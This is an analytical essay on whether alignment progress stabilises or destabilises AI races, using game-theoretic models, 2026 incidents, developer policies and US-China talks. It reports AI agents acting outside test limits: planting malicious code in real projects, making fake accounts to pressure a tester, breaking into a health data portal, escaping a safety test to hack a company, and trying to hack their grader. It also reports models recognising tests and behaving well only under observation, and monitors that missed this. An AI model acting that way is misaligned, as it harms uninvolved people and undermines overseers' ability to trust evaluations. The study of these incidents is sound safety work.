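A leader could try to make domination impossible instead of attaching a penalty to it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Developers could build AI that lacks the most threatening abilities, or AI that has them but refuses to use them for conquest, even when its operator orders it to. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* presents refusal as a strong remedy for the danger of a decisive advantage.

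An AI that obeys every order offers a rival no such protection. The rival needs the AI to follow a rule that the AI's own government can't override. As a first step, Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to a model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. Getting models to follow such a document reliably is largely an alignment problem, which researchers have not solved. Progress on it could therefore make AI more or less useful for domination, depending on what the document says and who can change it.

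Even a model that refused reliably would leave the rival with several worries:

- The rival would need to know that the refusal was real and permanent. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can often train the refusal away cheaply.
- It would also need to know that no secret model existed, which might require tracking much of the computing power in the United States.
- An AI that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people used to build them. Blocking all such research would also block a great deal of useful science.
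- The AI could help to build a successor that did not refuse.

Developers could extend the guarantee to later systems by training each system to help build only successors that carry it. But this would make it harder for people to correct an AI's goals, and many researchers consider the ability to do so essential for preventing a loss of control. The guarantee that would most reassure a rival could therefore bring back the risk of losing control of AI, which both sides had shared.

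Patell and Guest think a promise of restraint would probably fail to reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. They expect real governments to be less sure. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would use it to trample anyone. If the rival gave each of these three steps an even chance, given the ones before it, it would put its chance of being trampled at one in eight. The promise also has to last only until the rival catches up or finds another source of strength.

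A modest amount of trust can then be enough to prevent an attack. The laggard in the earlier example can expect 40 from attacking. If the leader's AI is certain to work and the laggard waits, it keeps 60 if the leader doesn't exploit its new power and 28 if the leader does. The laggard will therefore wait if it thinks the chance of restraint is at least 38 percent. If the AI would also let the leader win a war without any destruction, the laggard would keep only 10 from a leader that exploited its power, and would wait only if it thought the chance of restraint was at least 60 percent.

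### Would a rival really attack?

Several things could stop a rival from attacking even if it didn't trust the state leading in AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that attacks on data centres or computer systems might not end a rival's programme. China and the United States also both have nuclear weapons, so an attack by one on the other could lead to nuclear war. But either might take that risk, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, could also lead to war more easily during an AI race.

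Alignment progress would weaken the first of these restraints, because a powerful system that visibly worked would be hard to dismiss. Rendall and colleagues still consider loss of control potentially worse than war or being overtaken. They warn that apparent success in alignment could make governments complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have done, and that a well-aligned system might not stay aligned if it had to compete with powerful misaligned ones. They recommend spreading alignment techniques, which would directly address the danger of losing control but would do less about war or being overtaken, beyond signalling an intention to cooperate.

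A decisive advantage may also be out of reach. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance that a country would gain one above 50 percent if it alone developed superintelligence, but James Fearon is much more sceptical in his contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues. To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at almost the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could test beforehand. The defender could add decoys, or get around a perfect missile shield by smuggling bombs into the attacker's cities. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of its adversaries, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

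If he is right, the laggard has much less to fear from an obedient AI. Suppose a war would destroy half of the prize instead of 20 percent, both before and after the leader's AI arrives. Attacking now is then worth 25 to the laggard, while conceding to a leader whose AI works leaves it with 55. The laggard has no reason to attack, however likely the AI is to work.

The result depends on nuclear deterrence surviving the AI's arrival. If the AI would let the leader fight without being damaged, the laggard would keep only 10 if the AI worked and 75 if it didn't. The laggard would then do better to attack once the AI's chance of working exceeded 77 percent, even though a war now would destroy half of everything at stake. A mistaken belief that the AI will defeat deterrence would have the same effect. Even if deterrence survives, Fearon thinks that AI could help a state seize less vital territory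 and that states may protect their arsenals in ways that are themselves dangerous.

The remaining reply is that alignment makes treaties possible, because a government can promise to limit what its AI does only if it can control the AI. Suppose a laggard needs to be 60 percent confident that a treaty will hold. If it sees a 90 percent chance that the leader will try to keep its word, but only a 60 percent chance that the leader's AI will stay within the agreed limits, its confidence is 54 percent, and it attacks. If better alignment raises the second probability to 99 percent, the laggard's confidence rises to 89 percent and it can accept the treaty. But if the laggard sees only a 40 percent chance that the leader will try to keep its word, its confidence can't exceed 40 percent even if the AI is perfectly obedient.

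## What each side believes about the other's safety

A state that trails in AI and is considering a treaty has to estimate how reliably the leader's AI would stay within agreed limits, and its estimate could be wrong. States decide whether to race or pause based on the risk they perceive, which can differ from the actual risk of disaster. A new alignment technique can change the perceived risk without changing the actual risk, or the reverse.

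### Real and believed safety

In the earlier example of two equal states, a mutual pause lasts only if both think racing carries a risk above about 10 percent.

| Believed risk | Real risk | What the states do | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | Pause | 0% | 0.5 |
| 15% | 5% | Pause | 0% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 5% | Race | 5% | 0.325 |
| 5% | 15% | Race | 15% | −0.025 |

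States do worst when they wrongly believe AI has become safe, because they stop holding back while the danger remains. States that fail to notice real progress lose nothing in this example, though the example leaves out the benefits of having advanced AI sooner. If the states were going to race whatever they believed, progress would protect them whether or not they noticed it, because only the real risk would matter.

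### Openness about capability

Emery-Xu and colleagues study what states know about each other's capability, which is usually easier to observe than safety. They add luck to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* and use a number called decisiveness to set how much a lead in performance matters. A state ahead by 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65 percent when it is 6, and 88 percent when it is 20.

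One analysis compares races in which nobody knows any state's capability, races in which each state knows only its own, and races in which both states' capabilities are public. Public information usually makes a race safer than private information does. A state that can see it is far behind has little to gain by skimping on safety, so the leader can be careful too. When information is private, a weak state may take safety risks because it doesn't know that its rival is too far ahead to catch.

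Public information has the opposite effect when states discover they are close. If small leads decide the race (high decisiveness), giving up a little safety can turn a likely loss into a likely win, so each side has a reason to undercut the other on safety. If luck matters more, even close rivals gain little by giving up safety. In the paper's main example, public information is the safer of the two when decisiveness is below 6 and the more dangerous when it is higher.

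The size of the difference depends on how much capability varies. If capability ranges from 0 to 3, enmity is 0.9 and the better performer always wins, the paper's formulas give a 27 percent chance of disaster with public information and 13 percent with private information. With the narrower range in the main example, 0 to 1.44, the two chances are almost equal at the same level of enmity, at about 49 percent. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private information, because a state that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

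One of the paper's historical cases is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up. Instead, the Americans believed they were behind and hurried to build more. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. On the paper's account, knowing the true numbers would have calmed the Americans. But the United States learned the truth in 1961 and kept building, reaching more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so ignorance can't explain most of the build-up.

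The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 illustrates the danger of openness between close rivals. The Soviet Union publicly demonstrated a real capability, and the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later.

These results are about capability, but they also affect how states might demonstrate safety. A state that lets outsiders test its best AI for safety also shows them how capable the AI is. This is likely to calm rivals early in a race, when nobody knows which research will succeed. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. Once it is clear which approach will work and rivals are close, the same demonstration could start a sprint.

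### When rivals decide to stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model how far two firms will develop a dangerous technology before they stop for good. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built. The same model could apply to states.

A firm compares the hazard with its proportional gain from continuing, the rate at which its profits would grow if it advanced while its rival stood still. It makes this comparison because a rival that sees it stop will stop too. In practice both firms continue, so neither gets the lead that makes continuing look attractive.

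Suppose a firm's profits grow by 10 percent a year as it advances and shrink by 5 percent a year as its rival advances. The hazard starts at 2 percent a year and rises by about half each year. The firms stop after 4.0 years, when the hazard reaches 10 percent, although both would be better off stopping together after 2.3 years. If they believe the hazard is half as high at every stage, they continue for 5.8 years.

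| Believed starting hazard | Real starting hazard | When the firms stop | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4.0 years | 18% |
| 2% | 1% | 4.0 years | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 5.8 years | 20% |
| 1% | 2% | 5.8 years | 36% |

False confidence doubles the chance of disaster. A real safety improvement that both firms recognise leaves that chance slightly higher than before, because they still go on until the hazard reaches 10 percent a year and take longer to get there. They get the full benefit of the improvement only if they don't notice it.

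The effect reverses if the danger continues after development stops, as it might with AI systems already in use. Stopping then only keeps the hazard from growing, and firms that already face a high hazard have less to lose by adding to it. Suppose that each further year of development adds two percentage points to a permanent annual hazard and the discount rate is 10 percent. If the hazard is now 5 percent, the increase reduces a firm's future value by about 13 percent, so the firm stops even if continuing would bring a 10 percent gain. If the hazard is already 15 percent, the reduction is only 8 percent, and the firm continues for the same gain. Alignment progress that made existing systems safer could therefore encourage rivals to stop.

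### Slow news and weak trust

A firm that stops first falls behind until its rival finds out. If the news takes too long, both firms may race until disaster strikes, although they could also both stop. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is 1, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first unit of time. Both firms can then keep racing until disaster only if news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. If the hazard were 0.6 and nothing else changed, the threshold would be 7 units. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safer technology similarly shortened the delay that rivals could tolerate.

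Firms may also doubt that their rival will ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh define trust as the chance that the rival is rational, rather than a type that races whatever happens. A rival that wrongly believed its AI was perfectly safe would behave the same way, because it would see no reason to stop. Trust can therefore also represent the chance that a rival takes the danger seriously.

The table uses the same example, with news taking two units of time to arrive on average.

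| Hazard | Trust below which firms always race | Trust at which they may stop or race | Chance that two rational firms race forever if trust is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% to 17% | At most 4% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 17% to 24% | At most 10% |
| 0.6 | 38% | None | At most 37% |

As in the trust dilemma, safer technology means firms need more trust to stop. The figures are low because the hazards in the example are high.

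In this example, faster news first makes matters worse and then better. When the hazard is 1 and trust is about 8 percent, the firms may stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time, but they always race if it takes between 0.6 and 2.3. Below 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore end a pause between rivals that barely trust each other.

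### Why alignment is hard to show to a rival

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know the hazard. But a state has to estimate the risk from its rival's AI, often using evidence provided by the rival, which may have a reason to mislead it.

In the version of the two-state example in which each side has its own risk, suppose State A is already racing and State B's systems carry a 25 percent risk. B should stay out if it thinks A's risk is below about 6 percent. If B thinks A's risk is higher, it should compete, because that makes A's dangerous system less likely to win. If A's real risk is 10 percent, persuading B that it is only 5 percent raises A's payoff from −0.075 to 0.51. A would therefore claim 5 percent whether or not it was true, so B learns nothing from the claim.

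During a pause, A instead benefits from seeming afraid of its own AI, so B has reason to doubt A's claims to be afraid too.

Test results are better evidence than promises, but a misaligned model can recognise a test and behave well during it. Suppose state B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that state A's model is aligned. An aligned model always passes the test, and a misaligned model that doesn't recognise the test passes 10 percent of the time. If no misaligned models recognise the test, a pass should raise B's confidence to 91 percent. If half of them recognise it and behave well, a pass should raise B's confidence to only 65 percent. If nine in ten do, the figure is 52 percent, so a pass provides almost no evidence that the model is aligned.

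A could also run the original test ten times and show B only the best result. A misaligned model would then pass at least once 65 percent of the time, even if it never recognised the test, so B's confidence that the model is aligned should rise to only 61 percent.

B could ask to run the tests itself, but A might refuse for fear of exposing secrets, even if both governments wanted to prove that their systems were safe. Bucknall and colleagues also see a risk that joint evaluation could expose secrets.

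### What tests revealed in the UK

Testing a model's alignment is difficult even when a government and a developer cooperate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, explains in *Investigating models for misalignment* that alignment tests have to determine whether a model will misbehave, while capability tests measure what it can do.

In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, the Anthropic model Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project unrelated to the test, and made fake accounts to pressure the person who ran it. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test's limits in ways that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

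*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute then recreated the situation in simulations. The institute added as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that its target was a real person with no part in the test. When asked, Mythos 5 increasingly said that an attack would do real harm, but it still continued the attack in every trial when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models compared showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, although a simpler question produced clear evidence of it in only three. A model's answers about its own conduct are therefore weak evidence of what it will do.

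The institute also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of its runs, compared with 0.3 percent for the newer Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this. A rival state would have even more reason to attribute the improvement to the models recognising the test.

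Two models with equal scores could also have different reasons for behaving well. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code. In their written reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly treated an attack as harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because of practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often where attacking is easier, which its score alone would not show.

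Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model seems to think it is in a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment when the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test. Such tests are therefore more likely to alarm a rival state than to reassure it.

The institute had unusually good access. It could run the models with their cyber safeguards off and read their full written reasoning. But only a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted records of the incident, and the institute lacked the information about training needed to establish the cause. The United States and China would probably give each other's inspectors much less access.

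Developers can also misjudge their own systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test records that found three cases in which the company's models had broken into real computer systems. The company discovered a fourth only while gathering records for METR, an independent testing organisation. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. A government that relied on the first search could have given its rival a false account in good faith.

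### Would better inspection help more than better behaviour?

Since states act on what they believe, better methods for inspecting models might do more for stability than better-behaved models. The table shows a test of this idea with the two equal states, which don't know how dangerous the technology is and pause whenever they think the risk is high enough to make a pause stable. The last three columns give the average chance of catastrophe with no progress, with a perfect inspection whose result both states can see, and with a technique that halves the danger but leaves the states uncertain about it.

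| What the risk of racing might be | No progress | Perfect inspection | Half the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% or 5%, equally likely | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 15% (three chances in four) or 5% | 0% | 1.25% | 6.25% |
| 8% or 2%, equally likely | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |

In the first row, the states race because the average risk is just low enough to tempt them. Inspection helps more than halving the danger does, because it leads them to pause whenever the risk turns out to be 15 percent. In the second row, the states pause at first, and either kind of progress makes a catastrophe more likely. Inspection does less harm because it ends the pause only when the technology is safer. In the third row, the states race whatever an inspection finds, so only halving the danger protects them.

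Inspecting the technology can lower the chance of catastrophe only if the rival can see the result. Suppose that in the first row only A can inspect it, and A finds that the risk is 15 percent. B still thinks the average risk is 10 percent, so it races. A can't persuade B by announcing the result, because A would gain by frightening B into pausing no matter what the inspection found. Since B races, A does better to race too. The average chance of catastrophe stays at 10 percent, the same as without an inspection.

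The case for inspection is therefore strongest when both states can trust the findings and the danger is close to the level at which they would change course. It is weaker if better alignment could nearly eliminate the risk, because a technique that cut the risk to 1 percent would do more than perfect inspection in all three rows. Even a state that could confirm its rival's AI was obedient would still have to worry about the orders that AI might receive.

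No existing method approaches the perfect inspection in the table. Järviniemi and colleagues considered the models' written reasoning crucial to understanding the incident but had no clear way to verify it. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking its real target was part of the test. Anthropic found the same kind of reasoning in one of its own incidents and concluded that its monitoring system would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour. An inspector who relied on such reasoning could give both states false confidence, which is worse than leaving them afraid.

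## Has fear of losing control slowed anyone?

Better alignment can remove the restraint that comes from fear of losing control only if that fear was slowing someone down. In the earlier example of two equal states, cutting the risk of racing from 15 to 5 percent did harm if fear had led them to pause, but helped if they were racing anyway. We can judge which case is closer to reality by looking at what companies and governments did when they had reason to be afraid.

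Developers had plenty of reason to fear losing control of AI in 2026. In June an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian medical data ran into a security block and broke into a government health institute's data portal. In July other OpenAI agents escaped from a safety test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV recounts both incidents in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme about a possible turning point for AI in China and the United States. OpenAI did not notice the Australian break-in until August. If that fear can slow developers, it should have done so in the months that followed.

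### What alarmed Anthropic's chief executive

Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. The main reason for the speedup was that AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

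The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Similar but milder incidents had occurred at Anthropic, and he thought every leading company should act as if this one had happened to it.

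The essay also mentions cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. But both developments that changed his mind involve AI escaping human control, so fear of losing control explains the essay better than fear of misuse does.

He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, to check its safety practices and how it trains its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

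Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not limit its speed. The other two steps would, but they depend on other companies and governments. A player in a trust dilemma behaves this way when it doubts that its rivals will hold back.

### Why he rejects a pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

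The last of these reasons shows that developers see a weaker case for pausing if they expect to solve alignment along the way. Most of the models described earlier treat the risk of racing as a fixed number. Amodei argues instead that developers can make the risk very small through careful training, testing and safeguards.

Fear can also push a developer forward if it is more afraid of its rivals' AI than of its own. A commenter illustrates this with hypothetical numbers on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), which reproduces part of the essay. In the example, Anthropic thinks rapid development has an 80 percent chance of going well in its own hands and a 60 percent chance in anyone else's. If it has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, staying in the race cuts the overall risk of a bad outcome from 40 percent to about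 33 percent.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's participation leads others to race too. In the example, the world would be safer without Anthropic in the race if its participation made everyone hurry enough to add more than about 7 percentage points to each developer's risk.

Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks a leading company can also influence others to adopt better safety practices. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, those companies become more interested in that practice. This is some evidence that good practices spread, though it comes from someone with a stake in the claim and doesn't show how much faster the race has become.

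An alignment advance could strengthen or undermine this argument, depending on which companies have it. If a technique cut the risk from Anthropic's AI to 5 percent and left everyone else's at 40, staying in the race would cut the overall risk to 28 percent, so Anthropic would have a stronger safety argument for racing. If every company had the technique, the risk would be 5 percent whoever won, and Anthropic could no longer justify racing on the grounds that its rivals were more dangerous.

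### How much Anthropic slowed down

In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He also announced an experimental policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would extend the pretraining delay if necessary.

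*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much these measures would slow progress.

| Measure | Estimated delay (median) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting period of 14 days | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
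| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The waiting period matters more because it applies to every major new model and restricts the use of AI to build better AI. The estimates are very uncertain and assume that developers keep to the waiting period throughout the rapid progress. Lifland thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

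Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other or 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic would lose between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of that size over China if all progress stopped for six weeks, but only about 1 percent if the real delay is two or three days.

The longer waiting period in the table is Amodei's proposal for a law that would cover every leading American developer. He would therefore accept a delay four to six times as long if his competitors had to as well. This suggests that competition limits Anthropic's restraint more than a lack of fear does.

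The stated purpose of the pretraining delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Alignment work responds to the danger of losing control, while better security mostly prevents theft, so the delay had mixed motives. The waiting period is more clearly a response to that danger, since Amodei presents it as a step towards preventing AI from building its own successors without human involvement.

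Some readers doubt that the delay was a real sacrifice. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. The announcement also came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Amodei says a reputation for safety attracts recruits and sometimes customers, so the company may have had a commercial interest in a visible delay that sacrificed little. But the commenter who supplied the hypothetical numbers notes that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety, which would be a larger sacrifice.

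### Why the releases continued

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, before these incidents. The organisers of a public statement criticising the company cited that decision in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Competition is the most likely explanation for the decision, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that don't.

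Companies also kept releasing new models after the summer's incidents. In November, Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Commercial interest best explains these releases, though the companies may still have feared losing control and considered these particular models safe enough.

Fear seems to have had more effect on the most powerful models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 24, 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its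 releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

Fear of losing control clearly best explains those employees' concerns. But holding back a release does not necessarily slow the race, because a company can still use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments that help it build the next model sooner. Staff at the two companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would protect the public from some dangers but still let the companies use the models to speed up development. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

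### What the rest of the industry agreed to

Other companies supported the idea of pacing, mostly in forms that did not require them to slow down immediately. More than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter calling on the US government to help pace AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. The letter, as quoted by AI Futures Project, asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier". By mid-September the leaders of OpenAI and other companies had joined Amodei in making new commitments. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses these commitments.

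A company that fears losing control but can't risk falling behind would have good reason to ask for such tools, and so would one that wanted to look responsible without giving anything up. Endorsing the letter is therefore only weak evidence of fear.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. President Trump signed it with the heads of the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Gan describes the accord's four layers of safety checks:

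- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
- A separate internal team makes sure that the controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks them from outside.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, although it says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. It also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI.

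Because of that omission, Gan expects that the accord will not slow the race. A company that passes every audit still gains as much as before by reaching the next capability first. In Gan's model of three competing labs, suppose the audits led every lab to double the share of its computing power it devotes to safety, from 5 to 10 percent. The labs would respond by raising the share they devote to capability research from 50 to 59 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 67.5 percent, so the audits would make the race somewhat safer but also faster. Making the audits legally binding would not change the reward for speed.

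A cut by one company alone would not reduce the risk much more. If one lab cut its capability research to 10 percent of its computing power, the other two would cut theirs only to 46 percent, and the risk would fall to 68 percent. If all three had to stay at 10 percent, the risk would be 52 percent. Anthropic has not announced a cut close to that size.

Gan's verdict depends on the assumption that an audit can't stop an AI model from launching. In practice, an external auditor might find something alarming enough that the board committee delays the launch or the government steps in. Gan acknowledges that Gan's model does not measure how well such oversight works. But the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so they could ignore a bad result with little outside pressure.

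Fear of misuse seems to have shaped much of the accord, since it names cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, which are mainly things that people might use AI for. The accord also refers to alignment in response to the danger of losing control. Commercial interest best explains why the companies accepted checks but no limit on speed.

Lifland supports audits and embedded evaluators but thinks the approach is too modest. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think it would take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China. They therefore want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. Under their plan, if China were determined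 to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

This disagreement is largely about how hard alignment is. If alignment needs only one or two more years, domestic rules could give American companies much of that time, and an agreement with China would be less urgent. If it needs many years, an agreement is essential. Progress in alignment would therefore weaken the case for negotiating with China, even if every company remained just as willing to slow down.

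### The talks between Washington and Beijing

During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" where the Chinese one refers to AI. Neither announcement specifies which risks the governments meant.

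Earlier diplomacy explains the dialogue better than the summer's incidents do, because the US and Chinese governments had been discussing such talks for years. CCTV traces the talks to a meeting in San Francisco in 2023. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

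China's official reasons have varied. On September 28, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun described the dialogue as part of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" and a way to make AI benefit everyone (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Guo also said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. These remarks do not mention loss of control. "Strategic stability" here seems to mean steady relations in general, which is much broader than its meaning in nuclear strategy.

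Xi was more direct when he met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19. He said the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This is the clearest official reference to loss of control by either side. But it is one sentence in an account that also covers trade, drugs, fraud and Taiwan, and it does not commit China to anything that would slow its own AI development.

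American officials have put more weight on misunderstanding and misuse. In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Of these aims, the last is the closest to a concern about loss of control. Ten days later, according to AsiaOne, he said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, an argument that makes fear of misuse a reason to go faster.

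The White House has also rejected stronger limits. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the US-China dialogue on superintelligence must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

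### A channel for accidents

At the talks before the September summit, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Supporters compare it to the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about what the two governments discussed, suggests a more recent motive. In the spring, an American military analyst studied a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East using a chatbot, which wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. CNN revealed the incident on September 18, two days before the talks that led to the channel.

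Huxiu infers a connection only from the dates, and neither government has confirmed one. CCTV quotes Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, as saying that the two sides had already agreed on a channel in principle in May. The ship incident was also a failure of reliability, in which people trusted a mistaken report, rather than a case of an AI acting against its operators' intentions.

Little is known about how the channel will work. Rudd understood that it was operating by early October, but Huxiu described it in late September as still a concept. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements in mid-November still did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Huxiu reports that the two sides also had not settled who would decide whether an incident was a serious threat.

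The governments had promised another round of the dialogue in November. The Shenzhen summit produced the agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on basic AI safety measures, without listing them. Xinhua's account of the summit does not report a separate session of the AI dialogue. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

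A hotline can make a crisis less dangerous without slowing an arms race. The two superpowers kept adding warheads for decades after they set one up in 1963. The AI channel has begun similarly, and neither government has seemed to be holding back out of fear. The United States tightened its chip limits just before the Shenzhen summit. Bessent said afterwards that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the chips they were still allowed to buy, because China was trying to build its own.

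### What a visible alignment success would have changed

If researchers had convincingly demonstrated a way to keep AI agents within their instructions in early 2026, Anthropic would have had less reason for its waiting period and for part of its pretraining delay. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, abandoning both would bring the most important milestones forward by about a month at most. Anthropic would still have had to secure its model weights, perhaps more urgently, because a well-aligned model is more useful to a thief.

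Companies would probably also have released some of the powerful models they were keeping to themselves. Those releases could have affected competition more than the end of the waiting period, by bringing in new customers and money for the next generation of models. If the models really were safe, the danger that led companies to hold them back would also have been gone.

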